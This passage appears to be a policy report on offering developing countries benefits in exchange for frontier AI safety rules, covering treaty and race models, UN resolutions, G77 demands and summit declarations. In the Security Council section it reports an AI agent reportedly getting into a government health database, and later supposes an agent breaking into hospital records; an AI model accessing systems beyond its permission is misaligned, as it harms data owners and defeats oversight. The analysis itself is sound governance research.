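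The deals do not always need good monitoring. Stafford and Trager found cases where the laggard would comply even if the leader could not see its research, for instance when accidents were likely or the final breakthrough was far away. For cases where the laggard could not see the leader's discoveries, they modeled a deal in which the leader shares one at fixed intervals. If the leader happened to make no discoveries in an interval, it would have nothing to share and would appear to be cheating, so the deal could collapse even though nobody had broken it. A chip shortage that delayed a shipment could cause a similar problem.

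### Free-riding and treaties that enforce themselves

Economists call it free-riding when countries leave the burden of restraint to others. No world government can force countries to join a treaty, so the treaty has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that no member gains by leaving or by breaking the rules.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models many identical countries that each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose, for example, that cooperating costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. Four cooperating countries would each get 12 − 10 = 2. Three would each get 9 − 10 = −1, so three would not cooperate. A treaty with four members is therefore stable, because if one left, the others would stop cooperating and the one that left would lose its gain of 2. But a fifth country gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays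 out. With 200 countries, the treaty would still have only four members, although each country would get 590 if all of them joined.

A treaty among all 200 countries is stable only if cooperation is barely worthwhile. If cooperating costs each country 599, each gains 1 when everyone joins, and a single departure makes the treaty unprofitable for the rest, so nobody leaves. Barrett therefore concluded that nearly every country will cooperate fully only when the total gains are small. He also argued that a treaty that deters leaving deters cheating as well, because a single member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving.

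Karp and Simon (2012) showed that the pessimistic result depends on the formulas earlier papers used, and that large coalitions can be stable even when the gains are large. Barrett also assumed identical countries, which fits AI poorly because a few states contain nearly all the frontier developers. Those states could agree on rules without the other 190. Free-riding on AI rules is therefore mainly a problem among frontier states today, and it would spread to developing countries as frontier training spread there.

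Excludable benefits, which members can withhold from countries that stay out, can make joining worthwhile. In the example above, joining costs a country 10 and returns 3, a net loss of 7. If each member also received a benefit worth 8 that outsiders could not get, every country would want to join, regardless of how many others joined. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate agreement that reserves trade benefits for members. The reward only has to cover each country's net cost of joining, which can be tiny compared with the gains from full cooperation.

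The timing of the reward matters too. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites a distinction between getting countries to join with serious commitments, to stay, and to comply. A grant on signature helps only with joining. A yearly payment also gives a country a reason to stay, but it encourages compliance only if someone checks for it before paying. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* found that rewards work best while few countries cooperate, and that the best policy adds punishment later, though punishment is very difficult to apply between states. An AI agreement that followed this order would offer benefits before imposing penalties such as import bans.

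### Which benefits a provider can withhold

A benefit works as an incentive only if the provider can withhold it from countries that do not join, and it keeps working only if the provider can also stop it after a breach. The provider's cost also matters, because of the condition k ≤ δv.

| Benefit | Can the provider exclude non-members? | Can it stop after a breach? | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
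| Open-weight models | No | No | Low for each extra user |
| Hosted access | Mostly | Yes, at once | Usually below the sale price |
| Chips | Yes, while few firms make them | New chips only | Close to the market price |
| Training | Yes | Future courses only | Moderate |
| Cash | Yes | Future payments only | The full amount |

Open-weight models fail both tests. A company could send the weights only to members, but they could spread everywhere from one member's copy. A provider could still sell help with running the models, since running them costs money even when the download is free.

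**Hosted access** passes both. Companies already exclude whole countries. Dennis and colleagues list seven UN member states where ChatGPT was unavailable in January 2025, including Belarus, Iran and Venezuela. Users can get round such blocks with software that hides their location, but a health ministry can hardly run its records that way. Hosted access can also cost the provider much less than it is worth to the recipient. If a year's access worth 8 costs the provider 2, and compliance is still worth 10, the provider delivers at any δ of 0.2 or more. The weakness of hosted access is that anyone can buy it.

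**Chips** are excludable because, as Belfield noted, few companies can make them. According to MIRI, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. Chips also age fast, so the threat to withhold the next generation gets stronger over time, even if the provider cannot recall chips already sent.

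Training is the longest-lasting benefit because nobody can take back what an engineer has learned, although the engineer may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Training is therefore a good early offer from a provider that wants to show good faith, but it does little to hold a country to its promises.

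**Cash** is fully excludable, and markets do not give it away, so λ is close to zero. A government can spend it on whatever it needs most. But it costs the provider its full value, so the delivery condition is hardest to meet for cash.

None of the five benefits is best on every count. Hosted access is cheap to supply and easy to withhold, but countries can often get it elsewhere. Cash is scarce, but expensive to keep paying. A package that provides training at the start and chips or cash in stages is probably more credible than any single benefit.

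### Whether markets make the trade redundant

The redundancy problem corresponds to a λ close to 1 in the joining condition. In the worked example with p = 0.8 and no rival offer, the country does not join if λ is above about 0.81.

Redundancy is most plausible for access to models, because open models have spread widely and prices have fallen fast. Dennis and colleagues add that some advanced models were free up to a limit, and that most people will not need to build their own systems to benefit.

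Low prices may not last, though. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that some leading developers were selling at a loss, possibly to win customers, and warn that rising training costs could reduce competition. A government that turned down a safety agreement because models were cheap might see λ fall a few years later.

The redundancy argument is much weaker for chips and internet connections. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of urban residents were online, compared with 12% of rural residents. Neither cheap models nor a treaty offering subsidised ones would do much for a rural clinic with no connection. A provider could still add something by offering connections, electricity and computing power, but these are also the most expensive things to promise.

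Redundancy would also remove the offer of benefits as a reason to join. A country that already had access to everything it wanted would join only if the rules' value to it (s) exceeded the cost of following them (c). Providers would have to lower that cost or make the rules more useful locally, for example by including tests in the country's own languages.

Providers can also change λ themselves. Suppose exporters stop selling to non-members and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while p is 0.5. The left side of the joining condition is now 45 and the cost of complying is 20, so the country joins. It gets 20 from the market, 40 on average from the provider and 5 in safety, minus 20 for compliance, for a total of 45. Before the agreement was proposed, it had 60. This is a clear example of coercion, because the country easily meets the joining condition but ends up worse off. Judging whether a deal is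 fair therefore requires comparing joining with the situation before the offer as well as with refusing.

### When sharing makes a race worse

Sharing technology can change how states compete, a risk the conditions above leave out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both.

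Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait or deploy the technology. Deploying the most capable version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of disaster. A state at the second level can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by an amount between 0 and 1, called "enmity". Both states therefore prefer losing to a disaster. When several outcomes were stable, Stafford and colleagues looked at the least dangerous one, so their results describe something like the best case.

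Helping the laggard can raise or lower the risk. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners on safety, it waits while it is behind. Helping it catch up then gives both states reason to deploy early, which raises the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard's basic technology works fairly well, it cuts corners while it is behind. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk, because it can get the same performance more safely.

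Whether sharing does harm depends roughly on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's basic technology works. In an example where the cautious version carries a 1% risk of disaster, nobody deploys early if this product is 0.02 or less. With an enmity of 0.1 and a 12% chance that the basic technology has a decisive effect, the product is 0.012, so sharing does no harm. Most developing countries probably fall below the threshold, since they are far behind and do not want to defeat the United States or China. Sharing is worrying when it gives a middle power with a hostile neighbour enough chips and know-how to become a serious competitor.

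Safety knowledge can also increase the danger. In another example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoided the most capable version when it had more than about a 20% risk of causing a disaster. When the risk was below about 17%, the only stable outcome was for both to use it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though larger cuts would make one less likely. This is a reason to be careful about sharing small safety advances between rivals, but hardly a reason to withhold evaluation methods from a country that only uses models developed by others.

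Stafford and colleagues also got the same results when they added more states, or made accidents hurt only the state that caused them. But they assume that research moves at a fixed pace and costs nothing, and they caution against using the model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap between great powers. Their firmest finding is that lower enmity never raises the risk, which favours sharing money over sharing technology.

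*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants made unsafe choices largely in response to competition and their rivals' actions, and that their general attitude to risk did not explain those choices. Experimental participants are only a rough stand-in for governments, but the result gives some support to the picture of a frustrated laggard. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

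### What the models leave out

States compete for prestige as well as security and money. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Barnhart on the role of prestige in the US-Soviet space race. A government may want a national AI model for similar reasons, in which case subsidised access to an American one would be no substitute. A government may also refuse a profitable deal because the terms mark it as a second-class member. Adding a term for pride to the joining condition would predict very little, because it could explain any refusal afterwards.

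The joining condition also treats the rules as fixed, so the country can only accept or reject them, but real governments bargain over the text. A country that helps write the rules can lower c for itself, and one with a seat on the body that distributes the benefits can see early whether deliveries are late. Some governments may value this influence more than the benefit itself, and may reject rules they agree with because others wrote them.

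The model's biggest omission is probably domestic politics. The model treats a country as one person, but a digital ministry may receive the cloud credits while local companies pay for the licences. The ministry might sign a deal that harms the country, or the companies might block one that would help it. A government close to an election may also take a benefit now and leave the cost of compliance to its successor.

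The delivery condition also treats the provider as a single actor that pays k and receives v, but in practice a company such as Microsoft or NVIDIA may pay while the American government gets the safer world or the diplomatic support. The company will keep delivering only if the deal also brings it customers, or if its government pays it or orders it to continue. A recipient should therefore ask who pays each year and what that organisation gets in return.

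## What developing countries have asked for at the United Nations

The joining condition shows how large a benefit has to be, but not which benefits governments want. Since 2024, developing countries have used votes, resolutions and joint statements at the United Nations to ask repeatedly for money, technology and a say in the rules. In the main texts and bloc statements from those years, they have not offered to accept frontier safety rules in return.

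A government may mention technology and safety together for different reasons. It may be offering to sign a safety rule in exchange for technology. It may mean that it cannot follow the rule without help, since a ministry with no trained staff cannot report AI incidents. Or it may want both technology and safety without linking them. The difference matters when one side fails to deliver. If a provider breaks its side of a trade, the recipient can stop complying. But a country that only asked for help complying has promised nothing in return, so a provider that helps has no claim on its support.

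### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which governments adopted without a vote in March 2024. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, said it aimed to "build international consensus on a shared approach" to AI, particularly in support of the UN's 2030 development goals (Dumas Clarion, 2024). In the resolution, governments encouraged each other to find and reduce risks before releasing AI systems, and to let users and outsiders report incidents. They also called for help so that developing countries could share the benefits. Countries face no consequences for ignoring either request. The United States gained some prestige as sponsor. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, later cited the resolution and thanked the United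 States for its leadership.

In July 2024, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, as described in CGTN's *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA* (2024). Governments adopted it by consensus, as they had the March resolution on safety, and the United States supported it. Because capacity-building and safety were in separate resolutions, a developing country could support the first whatever it had done about the second. Neither sponsor asked for anything in exchange except support for its own text.

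In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that covers both AI governance and capacity-building. According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023 had found that international cooperation on AI was growing but leaving out the global South. The body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments agreed in the Compact to create both. They also promised capacity-building partnerships and asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for them, with a proposed Global Fund on AI in mind.

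Governments adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, setting the terms for the panel and the Global Dialogue. Research ICT Africa reports that the resolution's aims for the Dialogue include closing digital divides and building high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, so developing countries got a firm commitment to new institutions but only voluntary funding for capacity-building. The resolution does not make the institutions or the funding conditional on a country accepting evaluations or thresholds.

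### The vote on the scientific panel

When governments adopt a text by consensus, the outcome does not show how much each of them cares about it. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the scientific panel's 40 members, and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert Russia had nominated.

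Speaking for the Group of 77 (G77), Uruguay regretted the call for a vote. It wanted the UN's scientific panel on AI to assess risks and give impartial advice aimed at fair and inclusive access to AI. China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries' voices must be heard. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said the panel would let all states, "regardless of their technological capacity", engage on an equal footing, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

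The vote is good evidence that many developing countries will publicly oppose the United States to defend a UN body that includes them. It is weak evidence about their support for safety rules, because voting yes required no sacrifice and obliged nobody to do anything. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 recorded no position. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the G77, so the bloc's joint statement did not determine how every member would act.

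### What the Group of 77 asked for in 2026

The G77's own statements are more detailed. The group issued its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) on 13 January and at least five more under the same title, up to the Geneva Dialogue in July. The table lists the requests in each.

| Statement | Finance | Technology transfer | Computing capacity | Sovereignty or policy space | A say in the rules |
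|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77, 13 January | Yes | Yes | No | No | General call for inclusion |
| G77, 12 February | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| G77, 8 April | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| G77, 8 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G77, 13 May | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| G77, 6–7 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six statements mention finance and capacity-building. Only two mention compute, which researchers put near the centre of many benefit-sharing plans. These counts show which items diplomats raised most often but not how they would rank them, and the January and April statements were mostly about how to organise the Dialogue. None of the six mentions frontier AI, tests of dangerous capabilities, compute thresholds or incident reporting.

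The G77 came closest to linking benefits with safety on 13 May, when it discussed the Dialogue's sessions on trustworthy AI and human rights. It said there was little point in discussing accountability and oversight without real work to narrow technological divides, including technology transfer on preferential terms. In July it endorsed transparency, human oversight and other principles, but said they must come with concrete support so that all countries can implement them. A negotiator could use either statement as the basis for a trade, though as written both are about what countries are able to do. The G77 did not say which rules it would accept in return for support, or that it would reject rules that came without it.

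Some of the G77's requests would rule out the trades that researchers have designed. On 8 May it said that access to data, compute and models must be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". A benefit reserved for countries that sign safety rules would discriminate against those that don't. The bloc also objected to measures that restrict technology flows, which would include the export bans in the Trager and Belfield plans. It wanted capacity-building that recipients lead, and on 13 May it warned against standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement. A provider could meet most of these objections by giving every country a basic level of help and attaching conditions only to additional help, although the G77 has not said it would accept that.

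These statements come from "the Group of 77 and China", so China, a potential provider, helped make the recipients' case. China has an interest in ending restrictions on technology flows because American export controls target it. Poorer members may agree because any barrier could raise the price they pay for chips. The joint text cannot show how many of them would have raised the point without China.

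Some requests were modest. In April the G77 asked for travel support, which resolution 79/325 already provides for, and for meetings that do not overlap, because many of its delegations are small. It also noted that the draft agenda left out the Global Fund. By July it was asking governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation and no longer named the fund. This looks like a retreat to something rich countries might accept, though the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking for the fund.

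### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that, by the UN's final count, delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers. The meeting had four themes. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes the first two as AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications, and bridging AI divides through capacity-building and access. The other two were safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and human rights, including accountability and human oversight. Capacity and safety therefore had separate sessions, just as they had separate resolutions in 2024.

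Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the safety session, made its most specific proposal. She said the world needed a common way to prove that someone was implementing AI principles, rather than more principles. Before the 2027 Dialogue, she wanted governments to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Later steps would move towards countries accepting each other's tests and audits. Countries could adopt the parts in stages, as their institutions allowed. She called this "minimal viable interoperability", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

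Bogantes Zamora also explained that a country with no AI developer should care who designs the tests, because the countries and companies with the most compute have more influence over which risks get measured, which languages get tested, and whose certificates count. A model could pass every test in English and still help a fraudster who writes in Guaraní. A role in evaluations therefore offers these countries a safety benefit as well as status.

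Compatibility could also lower the cost of complying, which matters a great deal when recipients do not trust providers to deliver. But achieving it will take work. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the session that "transparency" in an international standard means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Infosys had tried to match such rules automatically and failed, because rules with the same intent required different controls. An adviser to Japan's government was more hopeful. Japan had compared a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies with a framework from Southeast Asia and found many more similarities than gaps.

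Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that if governments do nothing, states with little capacity to govern AI may have to adopt a dominant power's rules, which may not fit local conditions, or risk losing access to data flows, trade and investment. A country in that position has already lost some of its policy space, so a promise to respect that space gives it less than it appears to.

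The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) contains seven demands:

1. Developing countries should control how others mine their national data, and should benefit fairly from its use.
2. Governments should expand finance for AI infrastructure, including through the Global Fund.
3. They should strengthen capacity-building partnerships, including those between developing countries.
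4. Knowledge sharing and technology transfer should be mandatory, and should come with technical assistance.
5. Governments should promote open-source AI, so that countries can adapt it and avoid dependence on one supplier.
6. Regulation should aim at interoperability rather than uniformity, which leaves room for local approaches.
7. Developing countries should take a substantive part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

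The South Centre went further than the G77 by asking for mandatory technology transfer. It treated the technology as something rich countries owe, not something they would provide in exchange for signing an agreement. It did not say who would enforce the duty or how. This is the least likely of the seven demands to succeed, because private firms build most frontier models, and a government that accepted it would have to compel its companies to share what they know or buy it from them. The demand for open-source AI is easier to meet, but it would weaken any later bargain, because open models could not be withheld from countries that refused to sign.

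The last demand on the list, a role in setting evaluation frameworks, comes closest to frontier safety rules because it presupposes that there will be evaluations. The South Centre also wanted countries to have institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and it asked for results that are "measurable, financed, and auditable". An outside audit of whether help arrived would make the provider's promise more believable and give recipients a way to notice late deliveries.

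The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists its four areas of emerging convergence in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds real promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
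- Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Frontier safety is not among these areas, although one of the safety session's co-chairs reported that Guterres had called in Geneva for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them. This does not show that developing countries caused the omission, because an area of convergence needs nearly everyone to agree and the United States had objected to the whole process. The co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The same centre argued in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)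 that the Dialogue's wide membership makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that the Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China but could help other countries agree on safety baselines and shared incident reporting. It considers the Costa Rican proposal achievable even if tensions rise, because its parts are technical rather than openly political. That may be true of forms and definitions, but it seems less likely for the mutual recognition of tests, where a company could gain or lose a market.

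### The Security Council meeting on frontier risk

On 23 September 2026, France used its Security Council presidency to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The timing helped, because Australia's prime minister said the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

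Several speakers wanted the kinds of rules that benefit-sharing offers would be meant to win support for. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

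Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries must be more than "mere users" of other people's technology and should not have to accept rules they had too little part in writing. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Her complaint was about who wrote the rules, so a larger offer of cloud credits would not have answered it. In the remarks that Dunya News reports, she did not argue that the rules themselves were wrong.

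The American position was a bigger obstacle to any exchange. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he also argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Around the same time, President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News. In terms of the delivery condition, a government that thinks the risks are exaggerated puts little value on a developing country's compliance, so it has little reason to pay for it every year. Washington may still pay for other things, such as loyalty in its competition with China.

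China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as support for shared global governance. This is close to the G77's language and commits China to little. In these accounts, China did not publicly offer developing countries anything at the meeting in return for accepting tests or incident reports. Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide its own controls and that talks should stay between governments and run by consensus. The G77 also asks for sovereignty and an intergovernmental process, but a country can make these requests because it fears other countries' rules or because it wants hardly any rules.

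Britain and France were the most likely to support a trade of benefits for support on AI rules. The French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN, and his British counterpart said that the benefits of AI would come only once proper regulation was in place. In these accounts, neither country offered developing countries anything in return for joining. Both also have far fewer chips and models to offer than the United States.

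### What researchers and civil society in the South have asked for

Civil society groups, as well as governments, are making demands. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these groups sent the Dialogue's co-chairs more written suggestions than any other kind of stakeholder, and more than half of all the suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the most radical demands. In the APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argued that communities in the South already supply the AI industry with underpaid labour, minerals, land, energy and water, but have little power to shape or benefit from the result. They called for an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer data governance, investment in public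 compute, and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law under which every country has duties but rich countries have heavier ones. The African policy organisation CIPESA (2026) supported and published the statement.

If that account is right, rich countries would be presenting compute and money as a gift, and asking for a safety commitment in return, when part of that wealth came from the recipients. Under the same principle, a poor country could accept safety duties, but lighter or later ones, which fits Costa Rica's idea of adopting rules in stages. The argument supports sharing in general better than it supports any particular sum, because the coalitions give no way to calculate how much of a frontier company's income comes from Congolese minerals or Kenyan data labelling.

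Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, wants African states to resist "selective incentives that fragment Africa's collective position" and to avoid negotiating one by one, under pressure, over data, minerals and infrastructure. It says their delegations should instead arrive with a joint position based on the African Union's continental AI strategy. A menu of rewards like the one in Chips for Peace would cause that fragmentation, because a provider could sign up the countries easiest to persuade first and leave the rest with less bargaining power. Negotiating as a bloc would protect the weaker members, but it would also let one reluctant government hold up help for the others.

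Other groups asked mainly to be included in the discussions. Paradigm Initiative wanted rich-country processes to include Southern civil society and pay for it to take part, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called on governments to build human rights capacities as well as technical ones. The G77's position is somewhat different, since it wants member states to stay at the centre. Research ICT Africa points out that some African states both regulate and deploy AI, and it wants independent domestic oversight bodies. Including a government in international discussions may do little for citizens it monitors with AI.

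### Whether the price is voice or goods

One reading of this record is that providers are offering the wrong thing, and that developing countries would support frontier safety rules in return for a real part in writing them, not for compute or money. Wagner's speech, the panel vote, the South Centre's demand for a role in evaluations, and the argument about legitimacy from Oweke, the former G77 negotiator, all fit this reading well.

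A say in decisions has some advantages over goods in a bargain. A provider can quickly switch off a cloud service, but if a treaty gave a country a vote on a standards body, other members would notice and probably resist an attempt to remove it. The country would also receive its vote at the start, so it would not have to trust anyone to keep providing benefits. A seat costs almost nothing, at least if rich countries cover travel and technical advice for small delegations.

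Frontier states would give up some control by giving developing countries a seat. If 134 developing countries had an equal vote on the tests that American laboratories must pass, Washington would almost certainly refuse to take part. An arrangement that gives up less control might let developing countries lead on tests in their own languages and on the design of incident reports, and advise on tests for biological or cyber capabilities. Whether that would satisfy them depends on how often their advice changed the outcome. The Dialogue already lets every country speak, and the G77 plainly does not regard that as enough.

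The G77's measure of success also counts against the voice argument. In July it said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", not on the number of meetings and statements. All of those are goods, or close to it. Diplomats may also overstate the value of a seat, since they would fill it, and a finance or health minister in the same government might prefer the money.

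Many of the requests treat the capacity to build AI and the ability to govern it as inseparable. The G77 describes the next AI divide as one in access to "the capacity to shape technology". Experts at a workshop series reported in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* went further and said that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. That is too strong, since many countries license medicines and inspect aircraft that they could never manufacture. But they need trained staff and access to the product and its records. Testing skills, modest compute for running tests and a role in choosing the tests would meet part of both demands, and would cost far less than a national training cluster.

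The record does not fully support the claim that developing countries have asked for a say in the rules and not for goods. Offering goods without a say would probably draw the objection that Wagner made. But a delegation that has a say and lacks the staff to use it would end up approving technical drafts written by others. The cheapest package that includes both goods and a say seems to be one for evaluation and incident reporting, where the support and the safety rule are nearly the same thing.

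### Whether governments want the rules anyway

Mentions of AI in UN speeches seem to be weak evidence that developing countries' governments already worry about frontier AI and so need no inducement to support safety rules. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the UN described the main concerns as control, accountability and equitable access, so the total would include speeches about unequal access to chips as well as speeches about rogue agents.

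Some governments have spoken directly about risk. According to Digital Watch, Barbados said in a UN speech that unregulated AI poses significant risk, and Mauritius wanted multilateral negotiations on a global system for safe, secure, ethical and inclusive AI. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines said that AI called for a mature multilateralism. None of the three has a frontier developer to protect, which makes their concern easy to believe but also easy to express, since any strict rules would fall on others.

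Costa Rica offers better evidence, because Bogantes Zamora asked for specific measures that a safety advocate would also want, such as incident reports and comparable tests, and did not make them depend on payment. Bengio and Altman asked the Security Council for incident reporting two months later. Still, Costa Rica belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the World Bank recently moved it into the high-income class, so it can afford to run such a system more easily than Malawi can.

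Most developing countries seem to mean something broader by safety than frontier developers do. The G77 listed bias, surveillance, manipulation, job losses, and AI's use of energy and water. On 8 May it said that voluntary approaches alone "are insufficient to address systemic risks", but the harms it named next were discrimination, bias and exclusion. Child protection was the most specific safety issue among the co-chairs' areas of convergence. A government could care deeply about all of these issues without having a view on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

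The G77's agenda and the frontier safety agenda overlap in places. One incident-reporting system could cover both a chatbot that harms a child and an agent that breaks into a hospital's records, provided that its definitions include both. It would also be easier to hold technology companies accountable, as the G77 wants, if regulators could see developers' test results. Frontier safety advocates could probably win some support without offering anything in return by including the harms that governments already complain about. But the broader scope would reduce focus, since an agency that receives thousands of reports of biased loan decisions might miss the most important one.

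### What public positions leave out

Governments negotiating over money have reasons to hide what they would accept. A government that wanted frontier rules for their own sake would weaken its bargaining position by saying so, because others would have no reason to pay for its support. One that would never sign has little reason to say so while the offers are still growing. The bloc may also have said nothing about a trade simply because providers have not made it a specific conditional offer in any of these texts.

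Joint statements also omit large differences among G77 members. Chatham House notes that Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, which makes Brazil partly a provider of AI benefits. A small island state without a data centre might want subsidised model access and give up almost nothing by signing. India might refuse the same terms in order to protect its own developers. The G77's position is one all members could accept, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them would want in return for its support.

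Nearly everyone in Geneva supported "interoperability", but not everyone meant the same thing by it. Costa Rica used it to mean common reports and, eventually, tests that other countries accept. The South Centre used it to mean the freedom to keep different rules. A government could therefore praise interoperability in a speech and then reject a draft that required its regulator to recognise an American test certificate.

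The next Dialogue could produce better evidence. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" before the UN reviews the Compact in September 2027. They could circulate a short draft on incident reporting that lists duties, estimates what a small regulator would need to carry them out, and names a source of money. Governments could then say whether they would adopt the duties with the money, without it, or not at all. Their answers would still be bargaining positions, but they would be about a rule that governments could be asked to sign.

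## What the AI summits have traded

At the AI summits, governments have signed texts that address frontier AI by name, unlike the G77's statements at the United Nations. The texts are voluntary, so governments give up little by signing them. Even so, it is useful to know which developing countries signed strong safety texts, which signed weak ones, and what anyone offered them at the time.

### From Bletchley to Paris

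Twenty-eight countries supported the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, and the European Union also signed it. Ten of the 28 were low- or middle-income countries: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and gave developers a particular responsibility to test them. They also agreed to work on evaluation methods and shared research, but they set no thresholds and created no duty to report incidents.

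The ten developing countries that endorsed concern about catastrophic AI risk at Bletchley got very little in return. Resilience Intel's *Bletchley Park the quest for AI safety* (2023) quotes the relevant passage, in which governments envisioned "development-oriented approaches that could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" but named no sum, date or programme. That the ten endorsed it anyway suggests developing countries do not need payment before they will do so, but all of them except China were endorsing duties that fell on other countries' companies.

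Governments signed two main texts at Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten rich countries and the EU issued a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Nine of those countries were developing ones (the Bletchley ten without Brazil and China, plus Mexico). The statement went further on thresholds than any other declaration in the series, with ministers agreeing to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to prepare proposals before the next summit.

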